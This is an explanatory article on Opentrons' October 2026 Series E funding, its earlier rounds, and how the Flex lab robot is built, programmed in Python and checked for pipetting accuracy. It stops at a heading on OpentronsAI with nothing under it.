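# Opentrons' $40 million funding round and its AI laboratory robots

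## The October 2026 funding round and the company that raised it

Opentrons Labworks is a New York company that makes robots for biology laboratories. The robots move small, measured volumes of liquid between containers, which scientists otherwise do by hand with a pipette. Opentrons sells the robots and their software to universities, biotechnology and pharmaceutical companies, and diagnostic laboratories. In 2026 it also promoted the robots as equipment that AI systems could use to carry out the experiments they propose.

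On 29 October 2026 Opentrons announced that it had raised $40 million. Avego, a healthcare investment firm, led the round and BroadOak Capital Partners took part, according to Bipsiq's *Opentrons Labworks Raises $40 Million in Series E Funding Led by Avego* (2026). The lead investor normally negotiates the share price, and the other participants buy at that price. BroadOak had the lesser role, though short summaries of the deal sometimes describe the two firms as joint leaders.

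"Series E" refers to the round's place in a sequence. Young companies that sell shares privately usually call their first substantial sale a seed round and letter the later ones from A onwards. The letters don't indicate a fixed size or price, and this Series E was far smaller than the company's Series C.

Opentrons plans to spend the money on its robots, its software and what it calls data infrastructure, with AI-run experiments as the main focus. Bipsiq also lists new automation functions, faster development of experimental procedures, connections to other laboratory instruments and expansion into new markets. The same programme includes a shared online library of procedures and control of the robots through a language model (an AI model that reads and writes text and code). Bipsiq does not report how the $40 million will be divided among these aims or the company's valuation.

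Customers can already buy the Flex, Opentrons' current robot, and write software that controls it. The company is still developing a system in which an AI model designs an experiment, a robot runs it and the results shape the next design. The investors have paid partly for the existing business and partly for this system.

### The work the robots take over

Much of experimental biology consists of mixing the right liquids in the right amounts. Scientists measure these amounts in microlitres, or millionths of a litre. A drop from an eye dropper holds about fifty. They usually use a hand pipette, a plunger device with a disposable plastic tip. The scientist sets a volume, presses the plunger, dips the tip into the liquid, releases the plunger to draw the liquid up, and presses it again to empty the tip into another container. The scientist then fits a new tip so that traces of one sample do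 not get into another.

Many of these liquids end up in a microplate, a plastic plate with a grid of small wells, often 96 of them in eight rows of twelve. Each well holds one sample or one reaction. A common reason to fill a plate is to run an assay, a test that measures something about a sample, such as how much of a protein it contains. The exact sequence of steps is called the protocol. A protocol written for a person may leave gaps that an experienced reader fills without thinking, but a robot needs every step written out in code.

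A routine protein assay illustrates the labour. To measure 40 samples twice each, a scientist uses 80 wells of a 96-well plate. The other 16 wells hold eight reference solutions of known concentration, also in duplicate. The scientist adds 10 microlitres of sample or reference to each well, then 200 microlitres of a dye that turns bluer the more protein there is. An instrument measures the colour of each well, and the scientist works out the concentrations of the samples by comparing them with the references.

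One plate takes 192 separate additions. An eight-tip pipette cuts the dye step to twelve strokes, but the scientist still has to transfer samples one at a time if they arrive in individual tubes. Mistakes also matter most at small volumes. If the scientist draws 9 microlitres of a sample instead of 10, the result for that well comes out roughly 10 percent low. If she loses her place in a row, every later result in it may belong to the wrong sample. Duplicate wells catch some of these errors but double the pipetting.

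A liquid-handling robot makes the same movements with a motorised pipette that travels over a flat deck of plates, tubes and tips. It does not tire, but it repeats any error in its instructions. Somebody must still prepare the samples and place everything on the deck in the positions set in the code.

The case for buying such a machine has barely changed in eight years. SiliconANGLE's *Y Combinator grad Opentrons raises $10M for its biotech-focused robots* (2018) gave the two standard reasons, saving time and reducing errors. MilliporeSigma (2025), the North American life science business of the German company Merck KGaA, cited throughput and reproducibility when it agreed to adapt its assay kits to a custom version of the Flex. Throughput is the number of samples a laboratory can process in a given time, and reproducibility is whether the same protocol gives the same result when repeated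 later or in another place. The wider field is more ambitious. Riddle (2026), in *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots*, described laboratories whose builders want robots to take over researchers' most laborious and time-consuming tasks.

Most biologists still pipette by hand. In 2018 SiliconANGLE quoted an estimate that up to 90 percent of them ran their experiments manually, partly because of cost. The estimate came with a sales pitch for a cheaper robot, so it deserves some caution. Cost was not the only reason, either. In March 2024, after Opentrons had sold low-priced robots for years, its then chief executive was still talking about hesitation among scientists. The J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research centre that uses the robots in teaching, published his announcement of an education programme meant to make automation simpler and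 train students in it. Even a cheap robot needs someone who can program it, which helps explain the company's present interest in AI. Software that writes the code would remove that obstacle, which lower prices had not done.

### From a cheap robot to Covid testing

William Canine and Chiu Chau founded Opentrons in 2013 or 2014; sources disagree on the year. The company financed its first robot in 2014 partly through Kickstarter, a website where people pay in advance for products. The founders wanted to make an inexpensive robot with open designs and open software for laboratories that could not afford the large automated systems used by pharmaceutical companies.

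Professional investors followed in March 2018, when Opentrons announced a $10 million seed round from Khosla Ventures, Lerer Hippeau and Y Combinator, the start-up programme it had passed through. Its product by then was the OT-2, a benchtop robot that SiliconANGLE described as a personal liquid handler for biotechnology companies. Vinod Khosla, whose firm has invested in several Opentrons rounds, told VentureBeat that access to automation would make new drugs and biological manufacturing cheaper and quicker to develop. He also liked the open-source approach, which he expected to make scientists more collaborative, but his case for the company did not involve AI.

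During the pandemic, Opentrons began selling Covid test results as well as robots, running its own laboratories through a subsidiary called the Pandemic Response Lab. Large-scale Covid testing is mostly liquid handling. A laboratory takes thousands of patient samples, moves a little of each into plates, extracts the genetic material and adds the chemicals that reveal the virus. In its 2021 funding announcement, Opentrons put its testing volume at more than 4.5 million patient tests in a year, or over 12,000 a day, for hospitals and health systems across the United States.

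SoftBank Vision Fund 2 backed this larger company in September 2021, leading a $200 million Series C in which Khosla Ventures also took part. Robotics 24/7 reported in *Opentrons Raises $200M Series C Funding for Lab Automation, Led by SoftBank* that the money was meant to spread the company's platform around the world and pay for more diagnostic tools. A start-up database on the Spanish government's web domain, startups.one.gob.es, records a valuation of $1.8 billion. That made Opentrons a "unicorn", investors' slang for a private company worth more than $1 billion.

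The company description in MilliporeSigma's January 2025 announcement listed two business units, robotics and Neochromosome, which works on engineering genomes, but no testing laboratory. The laboratory may have been closed or sold, though a short description at the foot of a press release is weak evidence of either. Its absence is consistent with the worldwide fall in demand for Covid tests after 2022. This makes a fairly large difference when comparing the company's value in 2021 with its value now, because the $1.8 billion valuation included a testing operation near its peak as well as the robots and the genome-engineering unit.

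### A new chief executive and a new emphasis

Jonathan Brennan-Badal ran Opentrons through the pandemic and the SoftBank round and was still chief executive in March 2024. James Atwood replaced him in July 2025. Atwood had led the robotics unit since April 2023, the year Opentrons launched the Flex as a larger successor to the OT-2.

Opentrons announced Atwood's appointment as chief executive on 29 January 2026, half a year after he took the job. BD (2025), a large medical technology company, had already called him chief executive in an October 2025 release about automating its single-cell sequencing kits on Opentrons robots. The headline of Opentrons' announcement was about AI-driven drug discovery, and Myrtle Potter, who chairs the board, said in it that Atwood would guide the company as it began to "link conceptual AI to the physical laboratory world".

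The promotion of someone from the robotics unit suggests that the board saw robotics as the future of the business. The company's partnerships at the time support this, though they are of two kinds. The agreements with MilliporeSigma and BD are ordinary laboratory automation and don't need AI. They cover kits for particular assays. Scientists at the two companies write and check a protocol for the robot, so a customer who buys the kit can run it without working out the steps. BD promised early access for interested laboratories, so its part was not yet a finished product in October 2025.

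In February 2026, Opentrons announced that it would connect its robots with BioNeMo, the chipmaker Nvidia's software for training and running AI models of biology. The company argued that AI in drug discovery had so far mostly made predictions, such as which molecule might work or which protein to target, and that running the experiments had become the bottleneck. It said that robots that perform experiments in a standard way would remove this bottleneck and also produce data from which the models could learn. Atwood spoke of "physical AI", the industry's name for AI models trained to perceive and act in the physical world.

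A model can propose a thousand molecules in an afternoon, and no laboratory can make and test them that fast by hand. But pipetting may not be the slow part. Cells take days to grow even when a robot feeds them, reagents take time to arrive, and someone has to decide whether an odd result is a discovery or caused by contamination. A robot that handles liquids shortens only the liquid-handling steps, so how much it speeds up a whole project depends on how much of the project those steps take up, which varies a great deal between kinds of experiment.

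### How much the company has raised

Published lifetime totals for Opentrons vary by a factor of more than ten. Most of the disagreement comes from what each database leaves out.

The lowest figure is $20.1 million, in VCBacked's *Opentrons* (2025). It cannot be a lifetime total, since the SoftBank round alone was ten times larger. VCBacked lists a Series D in December 2025 as the latest round but gives no amount for it, so the figure is most likely the size of that round, which came between the Series C of 2021 and the Series E of 2026. This is an inference from a single commercial database, and the amount is the least certain in the sequence.

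TexAu's *Opentrons*, another commercial profile, gives a total of $241 million through 2021. The rounds with known amounts through that year add up to $230.6 million. The difference of about $10 million could be early funding. The database startups.one.gob.es lists several other seed investments, a Series A and a convertible (a loan that turns into shares at a later round), but gives an amount for only one of them, a seed investment of $30,000. Its total of €210 million matches the $230.6 million at about $1.10 to the euro.

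| Date | Round | Amount | Source of the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | Seed | $10.0 million | SiliconANGLE |
| 2020, according to TexAu | Series B | $20.6 million | startups.one.gob.es |
| September 2021 | Series C | $200.0 million | Bipsiq |
| December 2025 | Series D | $20.1 million (inferred) | VCBacked |
| October 2026 | Series E | $40.0 million | Bipsiq |
| | Sum | $290.7 million | |

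So the company has probably raised between $290 million and a little over $300 million, depending on how much early money the databases missed. Leaving out the Series D gives a total near $271 million. Form D filings would be better evidence. American companies generally file this form with the Securities and Exchange Commission after selling shares privately, and it lists the amount sold. The $20.1 million figure looks like it came from one of these filings, since companies tend to round the amounts they publicise, but that is a guess.

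Opentrons raised about two-thirds of its total funding in one month of 2021. It then went four years without a recorded round and, if the Series D figure is right, raised about $60 million in the eleven months to October 2026.

### Counting the robots

Opentrons cites the number of robots it has deployed more often than its finances. In January and February 2026, the company claimed more than 10,000 worldwide. By the October round, it claimed more than 11,000 in over 80 countries.

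Opentrons placed more robots over those nine months, but the two figures are too imprecise to show that it placed exactly a thousand. "More than 10,000" could mean 10,050 or 10,900, and the later figure is equally imprecise, so the increase could be anywhere from a handful to nearly two thousand.

Some of the robots Opentrons has delivered may also be sitting unused, because a project ended or the only person who could program the machine took another job. The count presumably goes back years and includes many OT-2s, some perhaps bought for the Covid testing boom. It does not show how many machines ran a protocol last week, how many are Flexes, or how many have ever taken an instruction from an AI model. Those three figures would be more useful than the total for judging the company's AI plans, and the last may be very small.

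Over ten thousand sales is still a lot for a laboratory instrument, and many scientists have at least tried programming the robots. The sales are poor evidence that the AI works, but if Opentrons does produce software that writes reliable protocols, the company will have an advantage in distributing it because its customers already own the hardware.

### Reading a smaller round with no stated price

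The October round was a fifth the size of the 2021 round and had no published valuation. The size of the round alone does not show that Opentrons is worth much less than it was in 2021, though that may well be true.

The share of a company that investors receive is the amount they invest divided by the company's value after the investment. If Opentrons' $1.8 billion valuation in 2021 included the $200 million raised in that round, those investors bought about 11 percent of the company. For the Series E, the amount raised is public but the valuation is not. If the company were still worth $1.8 billion, $40 million would buy 2.2 percent. At $400 million it would buy 10 percent, and at $200 million it would buy 20 percent. The outcome for the founders, the employees and SoftBank therefore depends heavily on the valuation.

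The lack of a published valuation is weak evidence that it has fallen. Companies like to publicise a valuation that has gone up and seldom disclose one that has gone down, but plenty also keep a good valuation private. Stronger reasons to suspect a fall are that investors were exceptionally generous to technology start-ups in 2021, and that Opentrons then had a large testing business that it no longer appears to have.

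Even a published valuation would be hard to interpret without the terms of the shares. Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which often entitle them to their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything when the company is sold. If every investor in Opentrons held that right on the full amount invested, a sale for $290 million would repay them and leave almost nothing for ordinary shareholders. A company can keep its valuation high by giving new investors stronger rights of this kind.

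The $40 million is an ordinary sum in this business. Automata (2026), a London company that builds automated laboratories, had announced $45 million in January. Opentrons' money would last twenty months if the company lost $2 million a month, and ten months if it lost $4 million. Opentrons is private and does not have to publish its revenue or losses, so outsiders cannot tell which figure is closer, or whether it loses money at all.

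The identity of the lead investor is more encouraging. Avego is probably new to the company, since VCBacked does not list it among the earlier backers, which include Khosla Ventures, Y Combinator and SoftBank. Existing shareholders sometimes put more money into a struggling company to protect what they have already invested. A new investor would not have that motive, so Avego's decision to lead suggests that a healthcare investor examined the business and thought the price was right. Bipsiq does not name SoftBank or Khosla as participants in the Series E. They may have declined to invest or put in amounts too small to mention.

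An investor judges a company's prospects, and Avego could profit if Opentrons just sold more robots and ready-made protocols to people who still design their own experiments. The investment therefore doesn't show how successful the AI software will be. Evidence of that has to come from the robot itself and from what happens when software tries to run an experiment on it.

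## What the Flex robot does and how it is programmed

The Flex is an 88.5-kilogram metal box, 87 centimetres wide and 84 high, with clear side windows and a hinged front door. Opentrons' *System Specifications* lists it as neither certified nor validated for diagnostic testing or for drug manufacturing under quality regulations, so it is a research instrument.

### The deck and what moves over it

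The Flex's pipettes hang from a gantry, an overhead frame that slides left and right and backwards and forwards, much like the claw in an arcade machine. The robot has no arm, though some reports about AI-run laboratories mention robotic arms. According to Opentrons' *Robot Components*, a chapter of the current manual, the gantry moves in these directions to the nearest 0.1 millimetre, and the mounts that hold the pipettes move up and down. The wells of a 96-well plate are 9 millimetres apart, so the gantry can easily reach the right one if the plate is in the position given in the code.

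The deck has 12 slots in four rows and three columns, from A1 at the back left to D3 at the front right. Each slot takes one object with the standard footprint of a microplate, such as a plate, a rack of tips or a reservoir (an open trough of liquid). A laboratory can add up to four storage slots along the right side. The pipettes cannot reach these slots, so plates stored there have to be moved within reach before the pipettes can use them.

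The gripper, an attachment with two parallel paddles, moves plates around the deck. Opentrons' *Gripper* describes how the paddles squeeze the sides of a plate while the gantry lifts it, carries it across and lowers it. The gripper has no elbow or wrist, so it cannot turn a plate over, take one out of a refrigerator or reach a machine on the next bench. It can lift 2 kilograms, far more than a full plate weighs, so shape limits what it can carry more than weight does. Opentrons' *Using Labware with the Gripper* restricts it to items whose digital descriptions include gripping instructions, which covers most flat-bottomed plates but not everything that fits on the deck.

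A laboratory that wants a robotic arm must add one to the Flex. According to Opentrons' product page for the Flex, *The next generation of lab automation is here*, the windows and door come off to make room for external devices "such as robotic arms". Such an arm is a separate machine that carries plates between the Flex and other instruments but does no pipetting.

The pipettes have one, eight or 96 channels, each of which holds one tip. The one- and eight-channel models come in two sizes, for 1 to 50 microlitres and for 5 to 1,000. The 96-channel models cover 1 to 200 and 5 to 1,000 microlitres, and each takes up both pipette mounts. The others take up one, so a laboratory can fit two different pipettes side by side. For the protein assay described earlier, it might use a small single-channel pipette for the samples and a large eight-channel one for the dye.

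### Modules and sensors

Pipetting alone rarely makes a complete experiment. Samples also need heating, shaking, purifying and measuring, and Opentrons sells modules for these steps.

| Module | Function |
|---|---|
| Temperature Module | Holds samples at a steady temperature between 4 and 95 °C |
| Heater-Shaker | Heats samples to as much as 95 °C and shakes them at 200 to 3,000 turns a minute |
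| Thermocycler | Heats and cools samples in repeated cycles, mainly to copy DNA |
| Magnetic Block | Holds magnetic beads in place while a pipette removes the liquid around them |
| Absorbance Plate Reader | Measures how much light each well of a 96-well plate absorbs |
| Stacker | Stores plates, reservoirs and tip racks beside the robot and delivers them during a run |
| HEPA/UV Module | Filters the air in the enclosure and disinfects it with ultraviolet light |
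| Automated Vacuum Module | Draws liquid through filters to purify DNA, proteins and peptides |

The plate reader matters most for experiments that software is meant to direct, because it measures each well without anyone carrying the plate to another instrument. It shines light of a single colour through the wells onto 96 detectors. Opentrons' *Absorbance Plate Reader* lists 450, 562, 600 and 650 nanometres as the four standard wavelengths. The blue dye in the protein assay absorbs light most strongly near 600 nanometres. Assays that glow instead of changing colour need a different instrument.

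European laboratories can automate pipetting on a Flex but may have to measure the plates elsewhere. In February 2025 Opentrons said it could not offer the reader module in the countries of the European Patent Convention, including Britain and Switzerland, because of another party's patent application and a German patent. The current manual still carries a warning about the application.

The vacuum module is missing from the manual's July 2026 list, so it is probably a recent addition. Its main published use is purifying plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy as they grow. Scientists usually do this by using a hand-operated vacuum or a centrifuge to pull liquid through a membrane that holds the DNA. Opentrons advertises a method that purifies plasmids from a pellet of bacteria with no operator involved. The company ran this demonstration itself, and someone still has to grow the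 bacteria and collect them into pellets first.

The pipettes have three kinds of sensor. Capacitance sensors detect when a metal probe touches the deck, and the robot uses this contact to find its position. An optical switch detects whether tips are attached. Pressure sensors detect liquid as a tip approaches its surface. Since version 8.0 of the robot's software, a run can also pause when the pressure in a pipette rises too high, for example because a tip is clogged.

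The sensors cover only some channels and some kinds of failure, though. According to Opentrons' *Pipettes*, the eight- and 96-channel models have pressure sensors only on their first and last channels. If the third well in a column is empty, an eight-channel pipette will draw up air there without raising an alarm. A single optical switch serves all the channels, so it probably cannot detect one missing tip out of eight. When the Stacker came out with version 8.6 of the software, Opentrons acknowledged that the gripper could not detect a failed attempt to pick up a lid. None of these sensors measures how much liquid a tip has delivered.

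### A run from loading to measurement

A serial dilution is a simple and very common example. A scientist who wants to know how little of a drug still kills a bacterium needs the drug at many concentrations, and the easiest way to make them is to halve the concentration repeatedly. She puts 200 microlitres of drug solution in each well of column 1 and 100 microlitres of plain buffer in each well of the other eleven columns. The robot moves 100 microlitres from column 1 to column 2 and mixes, then moves 100 microlitres from column 2 to column 3, and continues to column 12.

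The user first places the plate and a rack of tips in the slots named in the protocol. The user also enters the trash bin's position on the touchscreen or in the Opentrons App, because the bin has no electronics and the robot cannot detect it.

The robot also needs an accurate record of where its parts are. After attaching a pipette, someone fits a metal probe to it, and the robot touches the probe to fixed points on the deck. The scientist can then check that the tips line up with the wells of her plate. These steps calibrate only position. Opentrons tells users that they don't have to calibrate volumes, so a laboratory that follows the manual could run the robot for years without measuring how much it dispenses.

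When the run starts, the gantry moves the eight-channel pipette over the rack and presses it into eight tips. With 96 tips, the robot also has to pull the rack upwards, because pushing down hard enough to attach them all could warp the deck. The robot lowers the tips into column 1, and a motor pulls back the plungers to draw up the liquid. The right speed depends on the liquid. Glycerol flows slowly and needs time to rise into the tip, while alcohol tends to drip out on the way to the next well. Version 8.5 of the software added ready-made settings for watery, viscous and volatile liquids, which adjust the speed and can add a small pocket of air to stop drips. Since version 8.8, the tips can also follow the surface of the liquid as it falls, so that less liquid sticks to the outside of the tips and is carried into the next well.

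The pipette then moves to column 2 and pushes the liquid out. It mixes the contents of the wells by drawing them up and releasing them a few times, then drops the used tips in the bin. The robot repeats this process ten more times to complete the plate.

If the scientist has added a coloured dye and wants to check the dilution, the gripper lifts the lid off the plate reader, sets the plate inside and puts the lid back. The protocol has to close and initialise the empty reader first. Opentrons' *Absorbance Plate Reader Module* warns users never to move the lid by hand because they could damage it. The reader then measures the wells and the software stores the numbers for later analysis.

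### The work left to people

Before this run, someone had to choose the concentrations, dissolve the drug, prepare the buffer and fill the plate. The robot could have added the buffer from a reservoir, but someone would still have had to fill the reservoir. Someone also had to write or select the protocol, check that it suited the plate and load fresh tips.

A short run may need no one present, but longer runs often do need someone. The dilution uses 88 of the 96 tips in a rack, so a second plate requires a second rack. The Stacker can hold spare racks, and when it runs out, the protocol can pause and display a prompt to refill it. Opentrons' *Flex Stacker* documents the command for this. People also centrifuge samples, move plates the gripper cannot hold, and deal with errors. The robot's software can now recover from some stalls and collisions, but a person has to decide whether a half-finished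 column is still usable.

Afterwards someone removes the plate, empties the waste and wipes down the deck. In this example, the scientist still has to run the experiment itself, which means adding bacteria, leaving the plate in an incubator overnight and judging the next day which wells are clear.

### Writing the protocol

Protocol Designer lets users program the Flex without writing code. The user picks the robot, its pipettes and its modules, arranges plates on a picture of the deck, and builds the protocol as a list of steps. The Opentrons manual describes steps for transferring, mixing, moving plates, operating modules, pausing and taking photographs. The user fills in a form for each step, with details such as the source, destination and volume. The tool shows warnings and errors, and exports a file for the robot to run. For a single transfer, the user can enter the instructions on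 the robot's touchscreen instead.

Users can instead write the protocol in Python, a widely used programming language. Here is the full program for the serial dilution. Python ignores the text after each # sign, which is there for human readers.

```python
from opentrons import protocol_api

requirements = {"robotType": "Flex", "apiLevel": "2.21"}

def run(protocol: protocol_api.ProtocolContext):
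    # What stands on the deck, and in which slot
    tips = protocol.load_labware("opentrons_flex_96_tiprack_200ul", "D1")
    plate = protocol.load_labware("corning_96_wellplate_360ul_flat", "D2")
    protocol.load_trash_bin("A3")
    pipette = protocol.load_instrument(
        "flex_8channel_1000", "left", tip_racks=[tips])

    # The top well of each column; the other seven tips line up below it
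    top = plate.rows()[0]

    for i in range(11):                     # eleven transfers
        pipette.pick_up_tip()               # take eight fresh tips
        pipette.aspirate(100, top[i])       # draw 100 µL from one column
        pipette.dispense(100, top[i + 1])   # release it into the next
        pipette.mix(3, 100, top[i + 1])     # draw up and release three times
        pipette.drop_tip()                  # discard the tips
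```

The last six lines carry out eleven rounds of pipetting. To use 50 microlitres instead of 100, the scientist changes a few numbers. She could also have the code read the volumes from a spreadsheet or calculate a different volume for every well. Entering all those volumes in a form would be tedious. Python protocols can include settings, such as the number of samples, that a colleague can adjust before a run without editing the code. Protocol Designer is quicker to learn and adequate for a fixed routine like this one. A language model that writes protocols for the Flex can produce the same kind of code.

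The programmer describes the deck layout in the code, and the robot has little means of checking it. If the scientist swaps the plate and the tip rack, the code will still send the pipette to slot D1 for tips. The "apiLevel" line specifies the version of the programming interface, and older versions can lack the commands for newer modules. The plate reader needs at least version 2.21, and the Stacker needs at least 2.25.

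Users can catch many coding mistakes before the robot moves any liquid. The software checks the protocol and reports impossible commands, and since version 9.0 of the Opentrons App, released in April 2026, users can also view the planned steps as a visualisation. The check can miss coding errors. Opentrons warned that in version 8.0 it raised no error when a protocol asked for liquid detection from part of a pipette that has no pressure sensor. It also cannot detect that 100 microlitres was the wrong amount or that the scientist filled the wrong wells.

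### What is open source

The *Introduction* to Opentrons' manual says that the Flex runs on "fully open-source software and firmware". Firmware is the low-level code inside the motors and instruments. Anyone can read or adapt the software and firmware, or write programs that control the robot. The manual also says that the robot does not require Opentrons' own chemicals or plates.

The 2023 launch announcement described the robotics in general as open-source, but the manual's more exact wording doesn't cover the robot's mechanical design. It also leaves unclear whether related Opentrons products, such as its AI service and the software for regulated laboratories that it launched in May 2026, are open-source. Tips are an exception to the freedom of choice. AZoLifeSciences' *Lab Automation Next Generation*, an equipment listing with text from the manufacturer, tells buyers to use Opentrons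 Flex tips and guarantees performance only with those.

The same listing says that connecting the Flex to other companies' instruments always takes custom code, and that most customers will have to write some of it themselves. The robot's open software lets them do this, but a laboratory without a programmer gains little from it.

The software's public release notes list past faults. For instance, version 8.3.1 fixed a bug that had put invalid values into data exported from the plate reader. A scientist with odd plate reader results from before that update can check whether the bug caused them.

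### Accuracy and precision

Every pipette has two kinds of error, systematic and random. Suppose a scientist asks for 10 microlitres three times and gets 9.7, 9.8 and 9.9. The average is 9.8, which is 2 percent too low. This percentage is the systematic error, which manufacturers call %D, and it measures accuracy, or how close the average is to the target. Random error concerns precision, or how closely the repeats agree. Manufacturers express it as the coefficient of variation, or %CV, which is the standard deviation (a measure of spread) divided by the average. Here the standard deviation is 0.1 microlitres, so the %CV is about 1 percent.

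Opentrons publishes limits for both systematic and random error. Each pair of figures in the table below gives the systematic error first and the random error second. "Small" pipettes start at 1 microlitre and "large" ones start at 5.

| Volume, pipette and tip | 1 channel | 8 channels | 96 channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 µL, small, 20 µL tip | ±8% / 3.5% | ±10% / 6% | ±10% / 3% |
| 5 µL, small, 20 µL tip | ±1.5% / 0.75% | ±2.5% / 1% | ±4% / 1% |
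| 5 µL, large, 50 µL tip | ±5% / 2.5% | ±8% / 4% | ±10% / 5% |
| 50 µL, small, 50 µL tip | ±1.25% / 0.4% | ±1.25% / 0.6% | ±1.5% / 1% |
| 50 µL, large, 50 µL tip | ±0.5% / 0.3% | ±2.5% / 0.6% | ±2.5% / 1.25% |
| 200 µL, large, 200 µL tip | ±0.5% / 0.15% | ±1% / 0.25% | ±1.5% / 1.25% |
| 1,000 µL, large, 1,000 µL tip | ±0.5% / 0.15% | ±0.7% / 0.15% | ±1.5% / 1.5% |

Percentage errors grow sharply at the smallest volumes. A droplet clinging to the tip might hold 0.05 microlitres, which is 0.025 percent of a 200-microlitre transfer but 5 percent of a 1-microlitre one. At 5 microlitres, the small single-channel pipette's limit for systematic error is less than a third of the large single-channel pipette's. A protocol can therefore be valid code and still give poor data because it uses the wrong pipette.

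The Flex's permitted systematic error at 1 microlitre for a single channel is 8 percent, roughly half the 15 percent listed for the older OT-2 in Opentrons' *OT-2 Pipettes*. Its random error is 3.5 percent with the new 20-microlitre tips and 7 percent with a 50-microlitre tip, compared with 5 percent for the OT-2.

These limits are well within what the protein assay needs. The small single-channel pipette should deliver 10 microlitres of sample to within 1 percent on average, while the hand-pipetting mistake described earlier caused a 10 percent error in one well.

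### How a small error grows in a serial dilution

Pipetting errors matter much more in the serial dilution, because an error in one column carries over into every later column. If every transfer is exact, 100 microlitres goes into 100 microlitres and the concentration halves each time. Column 12 comes after eleven halvings, so its concentration is 1/2,048 of the starting concentration.

If the pipette delivers 98 microlitres every time, each new column holds 198 microlitres in total, and its concentration is 98/198 of the previous one instead of 1/2. That is 1 percent too low in column 2, which hardly anyone would notice, but the shortfall grows to 3 percent in column 4 and 7 percent in column 8. In column 12 the concentration is (98/198)¹¹, or about 1/2,290 of the start, which is nearly 11 percent too low. If the drug stops working at column 12, the scientist will report a threshold about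 12 percent higher than the true one.

An error of this size is plausible. Opentrons gives no error limit for 100 microlitres, but the large eight-channel pipette's limits are 2.5 percent at 50 microlitres and 1 percent at 200. A steady 1 percent shortfall would leave column 12 about 5 percent low, and a steady 2.5 percent shortfall would leave it 13 percent low.

Random error does far less harm here because some transfers come out high and others low, so the errors partly cancel. With a random error of 0.6 percent per transfer, the typical deviation in column 12 is only about 1 percent. Repeating the experiment averages out random error but doesn't remove systematic error. All eight rows of this week's plate and next week's could be low by the same amount, and the results would look reproducible until another laboratory tried the experiment with a different pipette.

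Whether a given fault matters depends on the whole protocol. If the same pipette also dispensed the buffer and fell short by the same 2 percent, each transfer would put 98 microlitres into 98 and the concentration would halve exactly. The error builds up when the buffer volumes are right but the transfers are wrong, as can happen when someone fills the plate with another pipette.

Weighing is the most direct way to find it. A microlitre of water weighs almost exactly a milligram, so 100 microlitres in each of 96 wells should add about 9.58 grams to a plate. At 98 microlitres the plate gains only 9.39 grams, a difference that an ordinary laboratory balance shows easily. The scientist has to work quickly, because evaporation also makes the plate lighter. Opentrons' teams use weighing to test the accuracy and precision of its tips, according to a company product sheet. Weighing a whole plate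 once gives only the average volume per well, so it could hide a single faulty channel.

A dye test can find that channel. The robot puts 100 microlitres of dye in some wells, and the scientist fills reference wells with a pipette she has already checked by weighing. The plate reader measures absorbance, which rises in proportion to the amount of dye in the well. If the optical density is 1.50 in the reference wells, it should be 1.47 in a well that received 98 microlitres. The reader's stated accuracy at that level is 1 percent plus 0.010, or 0.025, so the difference of 0.03 only just exceeds it and the scientist should average several wells. A leaking seal on one channel would show up as a whole row of low readings.

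The module cannot measure the finished dilution series. Even if column 1 had an optical density of 4.0, the top of the reader's range, column 12 would be at about 0.002, well within the margin of error. The scientist therefore has to test a single transfer and calculate the combined effect of eleven. If the pipette delivers 2 percent too little, she can change 100 to 102 in the aspirate and dispense lines and weigh another plate to confirm the correction.

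## Turning a written request into a robot protocol

To request the protein assay described earlier, a scientist might write, "Measure the protein in these 40 samples, in duplicate, with a Bradford assay." The Bradford assay is the method that uses the blue dye. This request leaves out most of what the robot's code has to contain.

### Choices the scientist left unstated

Each well will hold 10 microlitres of sample and 200 of dye, so the plate's wells must hold at least 210 microlitres. Plates for copying DNA often have conical wells that hold only 200 microlitres, and the conical shape is unsuitable for measuring light. A clear, flat-bottomed plate with 360-microlitre wells is a better choice, and the gripper can carry it to the plate reader.

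Filling 96 wells takes 19.2 millilitres of dye. If the scientist pours exactly that much into the reservoir, the run will fail near the end, because the tips cannot reach the last of the liquid, called the dead volume. If the dead volume is 2 millilitres, the eight-channel pipette, which uses 1.6 millilitres per column, will fill ten columns and run short in the eleventh. The loading instructions should therefore specify about 22 millilitres.

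The order of addition also affects the result, because the colour starts to develop when dye meets protein. If the samples go in first, the eight-channel pipette can add dye to the whole plate in twelve strokes, and all the wells start within a few minutes of each other. If the dye goes in first, a single-channel pipette has to add the samples one by one. At 15 seconds each, that takes 24 minutes, so the first well reacts that much longer than the last. The reference solutions should go in from weakest to strongest to limit the effect of traces left in a tip. *AEGIS* (Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026), a system for checking robot protocols, includes this rule.

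The same assay can use anything from 56 to 192 pipette tips, depending on how often the robot changes them. The scientist has 48 tubes, 40 of samples and eight of references, and each is tested in two wells. Using one tip for both wells takes 48 tips, while using a fresh tip for each well takes 96. Adding the dye takes only eight more tips if they stay above the liquid, but 96 if they dip into the wells to mix. The robot can avoid dipping the tips by mixing the plate on the Heater-Shaker.

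Published Bradford instructions usually give a wavelength of 595 nanometres. That isn't a standard wavelength on the Flex's reader, so the protocol has to use 600 instead. This works because the reader also measures the references at 600.

The scientist has to make some of the choices herself. At least one reference should contain the same buffer as the samples but no protein, so that she can subtract the colour of the dye and any blue that detergents in the buffer produce. She also needs a rough idea of how concentrated the protein in her samples is, because any sample above the strongest reference needs diluting first.

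### The request as code

With these choices made, the pipetting fits in the few lines below. They come after the setup commands, which load the plate, racks and pipettes, and before the commands for shaking, waiting and reading.

```python
# 48 tubes: 8 references, weakest first, then 40 samples
tubes = rack_1.wells() + rack_2.wells()
wells = plate.wells()              # A1 to H1, then A2 to H2, and so on

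for i in range(48):
    small.pick_up_tip()            # a fresh tip for each tube
    for well in (wells[i], wells[i + 48]):
        small.aspirate(10, tubes[i])
        small.dispense(10, well)   # the same sample goes into two wells
    small.drop_tip()

large.pick_up_tip()                # eight tips for all the dye
for column in plate.columns():
    large.aspirate(200, dye["A1"])
    large.dispense(200, column[0].top())   # release from above the liquid
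large.drop_tip()
```

This code would run, but its layout could hide a pipette fault. The second copy of each sample goes six columns to the right of the first, in the same row, and the eight-channel pipette uses the same channel for every well in a row. If the channel for row C leaks, both copies of every sample in that row get too little dye, so the duplicates will agree but both will be wrong. Putting the second copy in a different row would expose the fault. A scientist reading the code might spot this, but the robot's software would accept either layout.

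### How OpentronsAI writes a protocol

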